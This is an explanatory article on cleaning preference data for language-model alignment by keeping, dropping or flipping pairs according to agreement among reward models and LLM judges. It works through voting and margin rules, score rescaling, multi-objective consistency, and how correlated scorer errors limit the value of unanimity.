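# Filtering preference data by agreement among reward models, and the errors those models share

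## Preference pairs, automated scorers and noisy labels

Agreement filtering cleans the data used to teach language models what people prefer. The data consists of preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, and a person or a program has labeled one response better (chosen) and the other worse (rejected). Many of these labels are wrong or arbitrary, and checking them by hand is expensive. Developers therefore run several automated scorers on the pairs and keep the pairs on which the scorers agree. The set of scorers is called a panel, and the rule that keeps, drops or relabels pairs based on the panel's agreement is called an agreement filter. How well the filter works depends on which errors the scorers make and, above all, on whether they make the same ones.

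### A preference pair and its label

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a simple example of a preference pair. The prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The chosen response, which opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow", follows this rule, while the rejected one breaks it in its opening line, "In circles bright, the goldfish glides". Nobody had to judge the two poems, because the rejected one came from giving the same model the prompt without the rule.

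Most pairs offer no such shortcut, so their labels come from paid annotators, from users of a chat product who pick between two answers, or from another language model. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. Annotators often record how strongly they prefer a response, for instance on a five-point scale, but developers usually discard that detail and keep only "chosen" and "rejected".

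"Chosen" means only that a response is better than the alternative. Both responses may be correct, or both may be wrong, and the label can still be accurate.

### Reward models and LLM judges

A reward model is a language model that developers have altered to output a single number instead of text. They add a small layer on top of its final internal state and train it on preference pairs. The training uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which turns two scores into a probability:

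P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and σ, the sigmoid function, maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a reward model gives the rule-keeping poem 2.0 and the other poem 0.5. The difference is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts an 82% chance that a labeller prefers the rule-keeping poem. Scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same 82%, since only the difference matters. A raw score therefore means nothing by itself, and a 2.0 from one reward model is not comparable with a 2.0 from another. The useful quantity is the margin, the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. A negative margin means the reward model disagrees with the label.

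Training makes the recorded labels as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(margin), averaged over all pairs. With the scores above, the loss on the goldfish pair is 0.20. If someone had swapped the labels by accident, the margin would be −1.5 and the loss 1.70. The strength of the correction to the margin, 1 − σ(margin), would rise from 0.18 to 0.82. A wrong label that contradicts what the model has otherwise learned therefore pushes the margin about four and a half times as hard as the correct label would, which is one reason to worry about even a modest share of bad labels.

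An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to compare responses. A well-known prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench contains instructions to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, explain the comparison briefly, and then output a verdict for A, B or a tie. It also includes an instruction to ignore the responses' order and length and the assistants' names. Developers add other safeguards to this instruction. In *Clean First, Align Later*, a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, Yeh and Li (2025) also shuffled the order of the responses before showing them to their judge.

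A reward model learns its standard of quality from the pairs in its training data, including any errors in them, whereas a judge's standard comes from its general training and its prompt. Developers can therefore change a judge's criteria by editing the prompt. A judge also produces reasons that a person can read. However, its verdict can change from one run to the next unless developers switch off random sampling, and Lambert reports that judges tend to score lower than reward models on the benchmarks for this task. The distinction is not sharp, because some developers train language models specifically to be judges, and the term "scorer" here covers both.

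### How labels reach the trained model

There are several routes from labelled pairs to a better language model, which in this context goes by the name of the policy.

With reinforcement learning, developers first fit a reward model to the preference pairs. The policy then writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty limits how far the policy drifts from its starting point. Bad labels harm the policy indirectly, by distorting the reward model's scores.

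Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It applies the Bradley–Terry formula to scores computed from the policy's own probabilities. A response's score is higher the more its probability has risen relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. Training widens the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Lambert points out that standard DPO gives every pair equal weight, so a pair with a doubtful label counts as much as one with an obvious winner.

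*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also works without preference pairs. It needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" on each response, so n preference pairs become 2n examples. Its loss function is based on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's work on how people weigh gains and losses. In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, and it could match DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. If a panel of reward models agrees about one response in a pair but not the other, a developer who trains with KTO can keep just the first.

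### Why labels are noisy

Some pairs are much easier to label than others. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In one, a user asks to reschedule something for 10 AM, and one response keeps the time while the other changes it to 2 PM. Almost every annotator will choose the same response. In the other, one response offers concrete help and the other offers empathy and reassurance. Both are reasonable, so annotators will split. The rate of "wrong" labels therefore depends on the pair, and a single figure for a whole dataset leaves out most of the variation.

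*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) re-examined part of Anthropic's human feedback data and sorted doubtful labels by cause. Some were simple mistakes, often so obvious that the people checking them left no note. Some came from prompts with no clear standard of success, such as requests for book or travel recommendations, or from pairs in which both responses were just greetings. Others came from annotators applying different criteria, for example when both responses contained toxic language and the annotator still had to choose one.

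Annotators' slips are probably the smaller part of the problem. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several people had labelled each pair. Annotators held opposing preferences on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, excluding pairs with only ties or slight preferences. In the samples the researchers read, length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. For example, two responses to a question about whether gold or silver makes the better gift necklace ran to 356 and 53 words. Errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24% of disagreements, respectively. If two annotators disagree because of length, neither has made a mistake, and cleaning the data can't recover a true label because there isn't one.

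Published preference data mostly hides disagreement among annotators. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that major public datasets keep either one annotator's label or a single merged one. Reward models obscure the disagreement further, because their confidence is poor evidence that people would agree. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, one leading reward model tested by Zhang and colleagues gave its favoured response a 76% chance of winning on average, compared with 84% on pairs where the annotators agreed.

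Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some labels record no preference, because people asked for a judgement will give one, sometimes out of politeness and sometimes by making it up on the spot. When the researchers removed annotators who answered inconsistently, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Harmfulness is a contested question, however, and they accept that people probably do have stable preferences between a clearly good response and a clearly bad one. Consistency checks also miss differences in how annotators interpret the question. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" and one who always reads it as "emotionally supportive" will both look reliable.

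### Estimating the noise

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding label errors, on five common datasets to estimate how noisy the labels were. Each item was a single response labeled good or bad, rather than a pair of responses.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Responses | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
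| PKU-SafeRLHF | Humans and LLMs | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | Humans | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | LLM | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Humans | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | Humans | 355,456 | 47.77% |

Cleanlab uses a technique called confident learning, which *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes in detail. A model learns to predict the labels, and its prediction for each item comes from training that excluded that item. Cleanlab then calculates a threshold for each label. For example, if responses labelled "good" have an average predicted probability of 0.70 of being good, Cleanlab flags any response labelled "bad" whose predicted probability of being good is 0.70 or higher.

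A flag marks a disagreement between a model and a label, and either may be wrong. In *Wake Vision* (2024), an image dataset, confident learning flagged 632 validation labels, but people who inspected them found only 81 real errors. The rate in the test set was similar, at about 16%. This proportion may not carry over from images to chatbot responses, but 38.97% can't be taken as the share of Anthropic's labels that are wrong. Part of that figure may be an artefact, because HH-RLHF and SHP record comparisons. A response that lost a comparison can still be good, and could reasonably be classified as good when a model sees it alone.

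The method can also keep wrong labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 labels on scanned documents, found frequent, systematic errors. A model trained on those labels learned the errors and was confident in the wrong labels, so its agreement with them did not show that they were right. The audit had to fall back on human review.

### What a panel can do

One of the two uses of a panel is to check existing labels. Yeh and Li compare several ways of doing this. In one, an LLM judge scores both responses, and the label counts as wrong if the rejected response scores higher. In another, reward models trained on the dataset itself are used to find the pairs with the smallest average margins. In a third, six publicly available reward models vote on each label. In their experiments, using several scorers and removing the suspect pairs gave better results than relying on one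 judge or swapping the labels.

A panel of reward models can also create labels where none exist. A developer generates several responses to a prompt, has the panel score them, and pairs a high-scoring response with a lower-scoring one. This is cheap and quick, but a mistake made by the whole panel is harder to notice than when the panel checks human labels, because there is no human label for it to conflict with.

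People use several scorers in the hope that different models make different mistakes. If a reward model overrates long answers and an LLM judge favors whichever response comes first, they will often be wrong on different pairs. The two will then disagree on those pairs, and the filter can drop them.

The scorers on a panel may be less different than they seem. Two of the reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested came from different developers and had different base models, Gemma and Llama, but both were trained on parts of HelpSteer2. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but not very biased, while AI-generated preference data has little noise but a lot of bias. Adding more scorers averages out noise but does not remove a bias they all share, and researchers have found that automated scorers do tend to err together. If every scorer on a panel overrates long answers,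 they will all agree on pairs in which a padded answer beat a better short one, and the filter will keep those pairs.

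## Rules that turn several scores into a decision to keep, drop or flip a pair

An agreement filter can keep a preference pair, drop it or flip it, which means swapping the chosen and rejected labels. The procedure has five steps:

1. Every scorer rates both responses.
2. The developer rescales each scorer's ratings, so that a difference of one point means roughly the same thing for all of them.
3. The developer computes each scorer's margin, which is positive if the scorer agrees with the label and negative if it objects.
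4. A rule combines the margins.
5. The filter keeps, drops or flips the pair according to the result.

### Putting scores on a common scale

Raw scores from different reward models differ in their starting point and in their spread.

Only the differences between a reward model's scores matter, so the scores can include a different arbitrary constant for each prompt, as *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out. Suppose model A gives the chosen response 102 and the rejected one 100.5, while model B gives them 2.0 and 2.4. If a cautious developer takes the lower of the two models' scores for each response, both scores come from B and A has no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues fix this during training by adding a term that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. A filter can instead subtract the rejected response's score from the chosen one's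 before combining the models, which cancels the constants and leaves margins of +1.5 for A and −0.4 for B.

Subtraction does nothing about spread. If one model's margins run from −10 to +10 and another's from −0.5 to +0.5, their average is little more than the first model's opinion. A common remedy is the z-score, which *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies to each reward separately before adding them up:

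z = (r − μ) / s

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of that scorer's own scores. Subtracting one z-score from another cancels μ, so the scaled margin is the raw margin divided by s. Subtracting the scorer's average margin as well would be a mistake, because it moves the zero point. If the average margin is +1.0, a pair with a margin of +0.6 would come out at −0.4, and the filter would count an agreement as a disagreement.

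Another method, which *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) uses, maps each model's lowest score in the dataset to 0 and its highest to 1. A single outlier can then compress the other scores into a narrow range. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), on repairing images with several reward models, points out that two models can share a scale and still differ in variance. One of the baselines in *CSPF* (2026) centres each model's scores on their median and passes them through a log-sigmoid function. This flattens high scores but not low ones, so a high score from one model can't make up for a very low score from another.

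Even closely related models need this treatment. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models were trained from the same base model on the same data, yet their scores for the same response had an average variance above 4, or a standard deviation of about two points. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a two-point lead means an 88% chance of winning. But some of that spread may be harmless, since it includes the arbitrary constants that cancel in a margin.

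Rules that only count votes don't need any scaling, because dividing a margin by a positive number never changes its sign.

### The rules and their names

Let n be the number of scorers, mᵢ the scaled margin from scorer i, and a the number of scorers with a positive margin. Let m̄ be the mean of the margins and d their standard deviation.

| Rule | Keep the pair if |
|---|---|
| Keep if all agree | a = n |
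| Majority | a > n/2 |
| k of n | a ≥ k |
| Drop only if all object | at least one mᵢ ≥ 0 |
| Mean margin above a threshold t | m̄ > t |
| Smallest margin above zero | min mᵢ > 0 |
| Mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation | m̄ − λd > t |

Ignoring ties, all the voting rules are versions of k of n. Setting k to n keeps a pair only if all the models agree with its label, and setting k to 1 drops a pair only if they all disagree with it. "Smallest margin above zero" is the same rule as "keep if all agree", since the smallest margin is positive only when every margin is. The two rules differ once the developer raises the threshold above zero. In the last rule, λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against a pair.

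The voting rules are older than language models. In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, first published in 1999, Brodley and Friedl (2011) had several classifiers check each label and discarded an item if enough of them contradicted its label. In one test, they corrupted about 14% of the labels in a set of satellite observations of land cover. A simple classifier trained on the corrupted data was 76.5% accurate. Dropping only the items whose labels all three checking classifiers contradicted raised this to 82.8%, and dropping those that a majority contradicted raised it to 85.0%. The unanimous rule discards less good data but keeps more bad data, so they recommend it when data is scarce and the majority rule when data is plentiful.

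Names like "consensus" and "unanimous" are ambiguous, because a rule can require all scorers to agree before it drops a pair (lenient) or before it keeps one (strict). With six scorers, the lenient rule keeps a pair that five reject, and the strict rule drops a pair that five approve. Brodley and Friedl's "consensus filter" is lenient, as is Yeh and Li's VoteAll, which drops a pair only if all six of their reward models object. But "consensus" is strict in *DMAPO*, runhaoli-creator's code repository for filtering preference pairs with three LLM judges. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) asks a panel of language models whether a fixed procedure can check a given requirement, and it uses "unanimous" in the strict sense, so a requirement passes only if every model says yes.

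The choice of rule can greatly affect the size of the dataset. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a single reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the labels in several widely used preference datasets. If each scorer on a panel agrees with 75% of the labels, the strict rule keeps at most 75% of the pairs and the lenient rule keeps at least 75%. The gap between the two depends on how often the scorers disagree with the same labels.

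Ties also need a decision, especially with LLM judges that give whole-number scores. Yeh and Li's reward models vote against a label only if the rejected response scores higher, so a tie does not count against the label. A rule that requires a positive margin treats a tie as a failure.

### Five pairs, three scorers

Suppose scorers A, B and C give these scaled margins for five pairs. The column "Mean − d" uses λ = 1.

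| Pair | A | B | C | Mean | Mean − d | All agree | Majority | Drop only if all object | Mean above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.2 | +0.9 | +1.1 | +1.07 | +0.94 | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| 2 | +2.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.57 | −0.45 | drop | drop | keep | keep |
| 3 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.80 | −0.96 | drop | drop | drop | drop |
| 4 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.13 | +0.09 | keep | keep | keep | drop |
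| 5 | +1.5 | +0.4 | −0.9 | +0.33 | −0.65 | drop | keep | keep | drop |

Only pairs 1 and 3 get the same decision under every rule. Pair 2 passes the mean rule only because of A. If A's scores had twice the spread of the others and the developer had forgotten to rescale them, A's correct margin would be +1.0. The mean would then fall to 0.23 and the filter would drop the pair, although none of the votes would change.

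Pair 4 shows the opposite weakness. All three scorers agree only by small margins, but "keep if all agree" treats the pair the same as pair 1. If the margins are still close to Bradley–Terry units, a mean of 0.13 means a 53% chance that the chosen response is better. Requiring the smallest margin to exceed 0.5 would keep only pair 1. In pair 5, the majority rule ignores C's opposing margin, which is as large as B's supporting margin in pair 1.

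Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean margin and requiring a result above zero keeps pairs 1 and 4, as "keep if all agree" does. The two rules can give different results because the subtraction penalises any spread, even when every margin is positive. With the standard deviation multiplied by λ = 2, margins of +3.0, +0.5 and +0.5 give −1.02, so the filter drops that pair but still keeps pair 4, a near-tie, at +0.04. Eisenstein and colleagues got worse results from the minimum than from the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation. But they combined scores for single responses, to train and steer a model, so this may not carry over to filtering pairs.

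Developers can also remove a fixed percentage of pairs. Yeh and Li's smallest-margin method averages the margins of eight reward models that differ only in their random seed, then removes the 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of pairs with the lowest averages. A 40% cut would remove pairs 3 and 4 here and keep pair 2, even though two of the three scorers disagree with its label. This method doesn't require a value for t, but it removes the same share of pairs from a clean dataset as from a dirty one.

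The mean can also weight scorers unequally. *Follow-Your-Preference++* weighted each reward model by a measure of its quality and found that the choice of weights made a significant difference. Removing a weak model from the panel also seemed to help, even though it made the panel less diverse.

### When to flip

Pair 3 is the candidate for flipping because all three scorers give a higher score to the response labelled as worse. Swapping the labels changes the margins to +0.8, +1.0 and +0.6, which pass every rule in the table. A developer can use one threshold for all three decisions: keep the pair if the mean margin is above t, flip it if the mean is below −t, and drop it otherwise. With t = 0.5, the filter keeps pairs 1 and 2, flips pair 3 and drops pairs 4 and 5. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses two reward models to decide which pairs to keep and which to flip, and Yeh and Li tried both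 dropping and flipping with each of their voting rules.

Flipping a pair is riskier than dropping it. If the human label on pair 3 was right, dropping the pair loses one good example, while flipping it adds a wrong label. That label matches every scorer's ranking, so running the same panel over the data again will not catch the mistake.

### Agreement about different qualities

So far A, B and C have all measured the same thing, such as overall helpfulness. If they disagree about which response is better, at least one is wrong or the pair is a matter of taste. But some panels have one scorer for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and these can disagree while both are right. Agreement between them means that one response is better in both respects. Only one scorer assessed helpfulness, so their agreement is not a second check on the helpfulness label.

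*Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three answers to a question about whether siblings should be allowed to marry. A full explanation of why not scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness. A vaguer answer scores 0.5 and 0.8, and a bare "no" scores 0.4 and 1.0. The full explanation beats the vaguer answer on both scores, so that pair passes. Neither forms a valid pair with the bare "no", because the bare "no" is less helpful but more harmless than both.

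Xu and colleagues call this condition reward consistency. With k qualities and one reward model rⱼ for each, a pair is consistent if

rⱼ(chosen) > rⱼ(rejected) for every j from 1 to k

This rule applies "keep if all agree" across qualities, to stop training on one quality from undoing another. For two qualities and a family of training methods related to DPO, Xu and colleagues prove that adding the second quality pulls the model's update against the first if the pair is inconsistent, and never does if the pair is consistent. The proof takes the rewards as given, but in practice the filter relies on reward models and can only remove conflicts that show up in their scores.

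Such conflicts are common. In HelpSteer2, a helpfulness dataset, 60% of pairs failed the test for helpfulness and harmlessness together. To see how these pairs affect a model, Xu and colleagues took one already trained to be harmless and trained it further on different parts of a helpfulness dataset. They measured how often it responded harmlessly to dangerous requests, and how often GPT-4o preferred its answers to a baseline model's.

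| Further training on | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.38% | 35.90% |
| All pairs | 56.53% | 72.29% |
| Inconsistent pairs only | 43.12% | 74.12% |
| Consistent pairs only | 90.96% | 43.35% |

The filter protected harmlessness almost perfectly, but most of the gain in helpfulness disappeared. Xu and colleagues suggest that too few pairs were left.

Xu and colleagues make new pairs so that fewer prompts end up without a consistent one. For each prompt, a model writes eight more responses, making ten candidates and 45 possible pairs. The reward models score all ten, and the filter discards every inconsistent pair. From the rest it picks the pair with the largest gap, either on the quality currently in training or on an average of all the qualities. Xu and colleagues argue that errors in the reward models do little damage because the test depends only on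 which response scores higher. That is true of the consistency test, but picking the largest gap favours pairs whose gap a reward model has overestimated.

Developers can relax the condition by applying it to only some of the qualities. When Xu and colleagues trained for truthfulness and stopped requiring consistency on helpfulness, the harmless rate rose from 62.11% to 72.30% and the helpfulness win rate fell from 76.14% to 72.90%. Developers can also include some pairs that narrowly fail the condition. Adding 10% of these raised the helpfulness win rate from 71.13% to 73.04% and lowered the harmless rate from 84.42% to 82.11%. At 20%, the harmless rate dropped to 75.00%.

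When the model learned both qualities at once, the average of its harmless rate and helpfulness win rate rose from 63.60% with the original data to 86.67%, a gain of 23.07 percentage points. A comparison method that also sampled new responses and picked the pair with the largest average gap, but did not require consistency, reached 82.04%. Most of the gain therefore had little to do with the agreement rule, which added 4.63 points. When the model learned harmlessness first and helpfulness second, the total gain was 13.37 points, and the gain over the best comparison method was 7.05 points.

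### Votes among specialised verifiers

Requiring agreement on every quality is strict, so some filters require it on only k of n. MPV, the method in *Fault-Tolerant Preference Alignment via Multi-Agent Verification*, passes each preference pair to separate verifiers for factuality, safety, ethics and trustworthiness, and keeps the pair if at least k of them approve. In the paper's theoretical analysis, such a vote can "exponentially suppress" corrupted data under "mild assumptions", but it leaves fewer pairs.

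The assumptions have to include some limit on how often the verifiers make the same mistake. Suppose each of four verifiers wrongly approves 20% of corrupted pairs. If their mistakes are independent, requiring at least three approvals lets through 2.7% of the corrupted pairs, and requiring four lets through 0.16%. If all four wrongly approve the same 20%, the rule lets through 20% however many approvals it requires.

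When verifiers specialise, a majority rule can also overrule the one built to catch a particular problem. Suppose a pair's chosen response is accurate but dangerous. The factuality verifier should approve the pair, and if the ethics and trustworthiness verifiers miss the danger, a three-of-four rule keeps it even though the fourth verifier, built to catch such danger, rejects it. *MIRA* (2026), a method for generating videos of hands handling objects, avoids this with a veto. Three scorers, each covering a different aspect of the video, can vote for a candidate, vote against it or abstain. The chosen video needs at least two votes for and none against, and the rejected video needs at least two against and none for. If a group of candidates does not contain exactly one of each, the filter discards the whole group.

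## What agreement implies when scorers err independently and when they err together

The value of the four verifiers' approval, like that of agreement in any panel, depends on whether the members err independently or together.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how far one can trust a majority. Suppose an odd number n of people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter is right with the same probability p, which is above 1/2, and their errors are independent, then the probability that the majority is right increases with n and approaches 1.

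If three scorers err independently and are each right 75% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.75³ = 0.422, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.422. The majority is therefore right on 84.4% of pairs. This rises to 89.6% with five scorers and 95.1% with nine. The theorem assumes that one response is better, so it does not apply to pairs where annotators split over taste.

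Independence means that if one scorer is wrong about a pair, the others are no more likely than usual to be wrong about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against assuming that voters are independent because they don't influence each other. A secret ballot prevents influence, but voters who have all read the same misleading evidence will still tend to err together. Reward models trained on the same preference data will also tend to err together, although they never see each other's scores.

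Looking only at pairs with the same common cause of error can restore independence. Among pairs in which a padded answer competes with a better short one, the scorers' remaining errors may well be independent. But Condorcet's theorem also requires scorers to be right more than half the time, and those that overrate length are not on these pairs. Suppose scorers are 90% accurate on four-fifths of pairs and 10% accurate on the padded fifth, for an average of 74%. Adding scorers moves the majority's accuracy toward 100% on the four-fifths and toward 0% on the padded fifth, so its overall accuracy approaches 80%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general limit as the share of cases in which voters do better than chance, plus half the share in which they do exactly as well as chance.

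### The precision of unanimous labels

For a filter that requires unanimity, the important figure is the precision of the kept pairs, the share whose label is right. Under independence it follows in three steps:

1. All n scorers are right with probability pⁿ.
2. All n are wrong with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Since there are only two responses to choose from, they then all pick the same wrong one.
3. The filter keeps the pair in both cases, so

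precision = pⁿ / (pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ)

If three scorers are each right 75% of the time and err independently, the probability that their unanimous label is correct is 0.4219 / (0.4219 + 0.0156), or 96.4%. The denominator is the retention, the share of pairs the filter keeps, which is 43.8% here.

The formula is easier to follow as odds. A scorer that is right 75% of the time is right three times as often as it is wrong, so each additional scorer that agrees multiplies the odds by three. Three scorers give odds of 27 to 1, and five give 243 to 1. A dissenting vote divides the odds by three, so only the size of the lead matters, and a 6–3 vote is as strong as a 3–0 vote. A majority rule ignores the size of the lead and treats 8–6 and 14–0 alike. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give an example with 14 advisers, each 70%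 accurate, whose majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8–6.

Unanimity quickly becomes rare as a panel of independent scorers grows. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that with 20 advisers at 90% accuracy, at least two will dissent about 61% of the time, even though the majority is almost never wrong. Nine independent scorers at 75% accuracy would agree unanimously on only 7.5% of pairs. If a real panel of nine is unanimous on half the pairs, the scorers may be making the same mistakes, but many of the pairs may also be easy. Sasahara and colleagues therefore count a lack of disagreement as evidence of dependence only after adjusting for easy questions and differences in accuracy.

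These figures are for a panel that creates labels. When a panel checks existing labels, the original label works like one more vote. If a human label is also right 75% of the time and errs independently of three such scorers, all four agree on 32.0% of pairs, and the label is correct for 98.8% of those.

### When the scorers share a verdict

A simple model shows how these figures change when errors are not independent. With probability c, all the scorers share one verdict, which is right with probability p. Otherwise, they vote independently, each with accuracy p. Each scorer is therefore right with probability p, whatever the value of c.

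In this model, c is the correlation between any two scorers' errors. Two scorers are both wrong with probability c(1 − p) + (1 − c)(1 − p)², compared with (1 − p)² if they erred independently. The difference, c·p(1 − p), is the covariance of their errors, and dividing it by p(1 − p), the variance of a single right-or-wrong outcome, gives c. With p = 0.75 and c = 0.4, two scorers are both wrong on 13.75% of preference pairs, compared with 6.25% under independence.

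Precision now has an extra term above and below the line:

precision = [c·p + (1 − c)pⁿ] / [c + (1 − c)(pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ)]

| Scorers | Kept, independent | Precision, independent | Kept, c = 0.4 | Precision, c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| 3 | 43.8% | 96.4% | 66.3% | 83.5% |
| 5 | 23.8% | 99.6% | 54.3% | 81.5% |
| 9 | 7.5% | 99.99% | 44.5% | 77.5% |
| Very many | near 0% | near 100% | near 40% | near 75% |

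With c = 0.4, precision is highest at three scorers, then falls towards the accuracy of a single scorer as more are added. Out of 1,000 pairs, the scorers share a verdict on 400, which is right for 300 and wrong for 100. All 400 pass the filter, however many scorers there are. On the other 600, the scorers vote independently. Three scorers agree on the right answer for about 253 of these pairs and on the wrong one for about 9, while nine scorers agree on the right answer for only about 45 and almost never on the wrong one. Going from three scorers to nine therefore removes about 208 good labels and 9 bad ones, but none of the 100 bad labels from shared verdicts.

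Requiring unanimity can be worse than not filtering at all. In the same model, a simple majority of nine scorers labels all 1,000 pairs with 87.1% accuracy, compared with 77.5% accuracy on the 445 unanimous pairs. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found a similar effect in examples from archaeology, legal evidence and prime-number testing for cryptography. Once they allowed for a small chance that the whole process had failed, further unanimous evidence could lower confidence in the conclusion.

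Adding an independent human label raises precision much more than adding scorers does. Requiring three scorers with c = 0.4 to also agree with a human label that is right 75% of the time raises precision from 83.5% to 93.8%. But the label's errors must be independent of the panel's, which is doubtful if the reward models learned from the same annotators.

A weak point of the model is its assumption that shared verdicts are only as accurate as a single scorer. With nine scorers, this implies that the majority is right on 94.7% of the disputed pairs, which would make disputed labels safer than unanimous ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the opposite when nine LLM judges were given 1,000 items from a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The judges were right on 90.9% of the 319 items they agreed on unanimously, but their majority was right on only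 63.1% of the rest. This is probably because many unanimous items are easy. If shared verdicts were right 95% of the time, precision in the model would approach 95% as the panel grew.

The fall towards 75% results from the model's assumptions, so a real panel should not be expected to match that exact figure. But the gap between independent and actual scorers is real. Kohli calculates that independent judges would be wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous items, whereas the actual judges were wrong on 9.1%.

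### The effective number of scorers

Overlap in scorers' errors is commonly expressed as the number of independent scorers that would be as informative as the panel. The formula for this number comes from survey sampling, where Leslie Kish published it in 1965 to account for respondents who resemble each other.

Suppose k scorers have errors with the same variance σ², and the correlation between any two of them is φ. The variance of their average error is

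σ² × [1 + (k − 1)φ] / k

Independent scorers would have a variance of σ²/k. The effective number of scorers is the number of independent ones that would give the panel's actual variance:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The effective number of independent scorers in a panel of k is k when their errors are uncorrelated (φ = 0) and 1 when they are perfectly correlated (φ = 1). With φ = 0.4, three scorers are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, five to 1.92 and nine to 2.14. As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/φ, so a panel with this correlation can never be equivalent to more than 2.5 independent scorers. Negative correlation would raise the effective number above k, because scorers would tend to make up for each other's errors, but Kohli measured an average φ of 0.39 among the nine judges.

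*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives the same formula for reports that all draw on one flawed source. Rereading the source reduces the reader's own mistakes but cannot correct those in the source, and an exact copy of an earlier report adds no information. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same ceiling of 1/φ for experts who state probabilities.

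The formula works best for averages, such as the mean margin. It assumes that all pairs of scorers are about equally correlated, but if their error variances are equal, the average correlation is enough. It does not give the precision of unanimous labels. For nine scorers with φ = 0.4, using the effective number as n in the earlier formula gives 91.3%, but the shared-verdict model gives 77.5%, and another model with the same correlation gives a figure well above 91.3%.

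### The same correlation can hide different risks

The other model is older and comes from the study of voting. In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) analyses voters who are influenced by an opinion leader. Each voter independently copies the leader with probability π and otherwise uses their own judgement. Karge shows that if the leader is as accurate as everyone else, the correlation between two votes is π², so a correlation of 0.4 means each voter copies the leader about 63% of the time.

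For scorers with p = 0.75, this model gives a precision of 85.6% with three scorers, 90.3% with five and 95.8% with nine. Precision rises with panel size because, when the opinion leader is wrong, each scorer still has a 28% chance of ignoring the leader and getting the pair right, so nine scorers are all wrong only about 5% of the time. It falls in the shared-verdict model, where the error affects either every scorer or none. The correlation doesn't show whether a shared flaw affects all the scorers on the same pair or only most of them, which a developer would need to know.

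Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that this is a general problem. With three or more models, the correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all of them are wrong at once. The proof is a small example, with three models that are each wrong half the time:

| Number of models wrong | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3/4 |
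| 2 | 3/4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/4 |

In both cases, any two models are both wrong a quarter of the time, as often as two independent fair coins both land on heads, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet the three models are never all wrong at once in case A, while in case B they are all wrong a quarter of the time.

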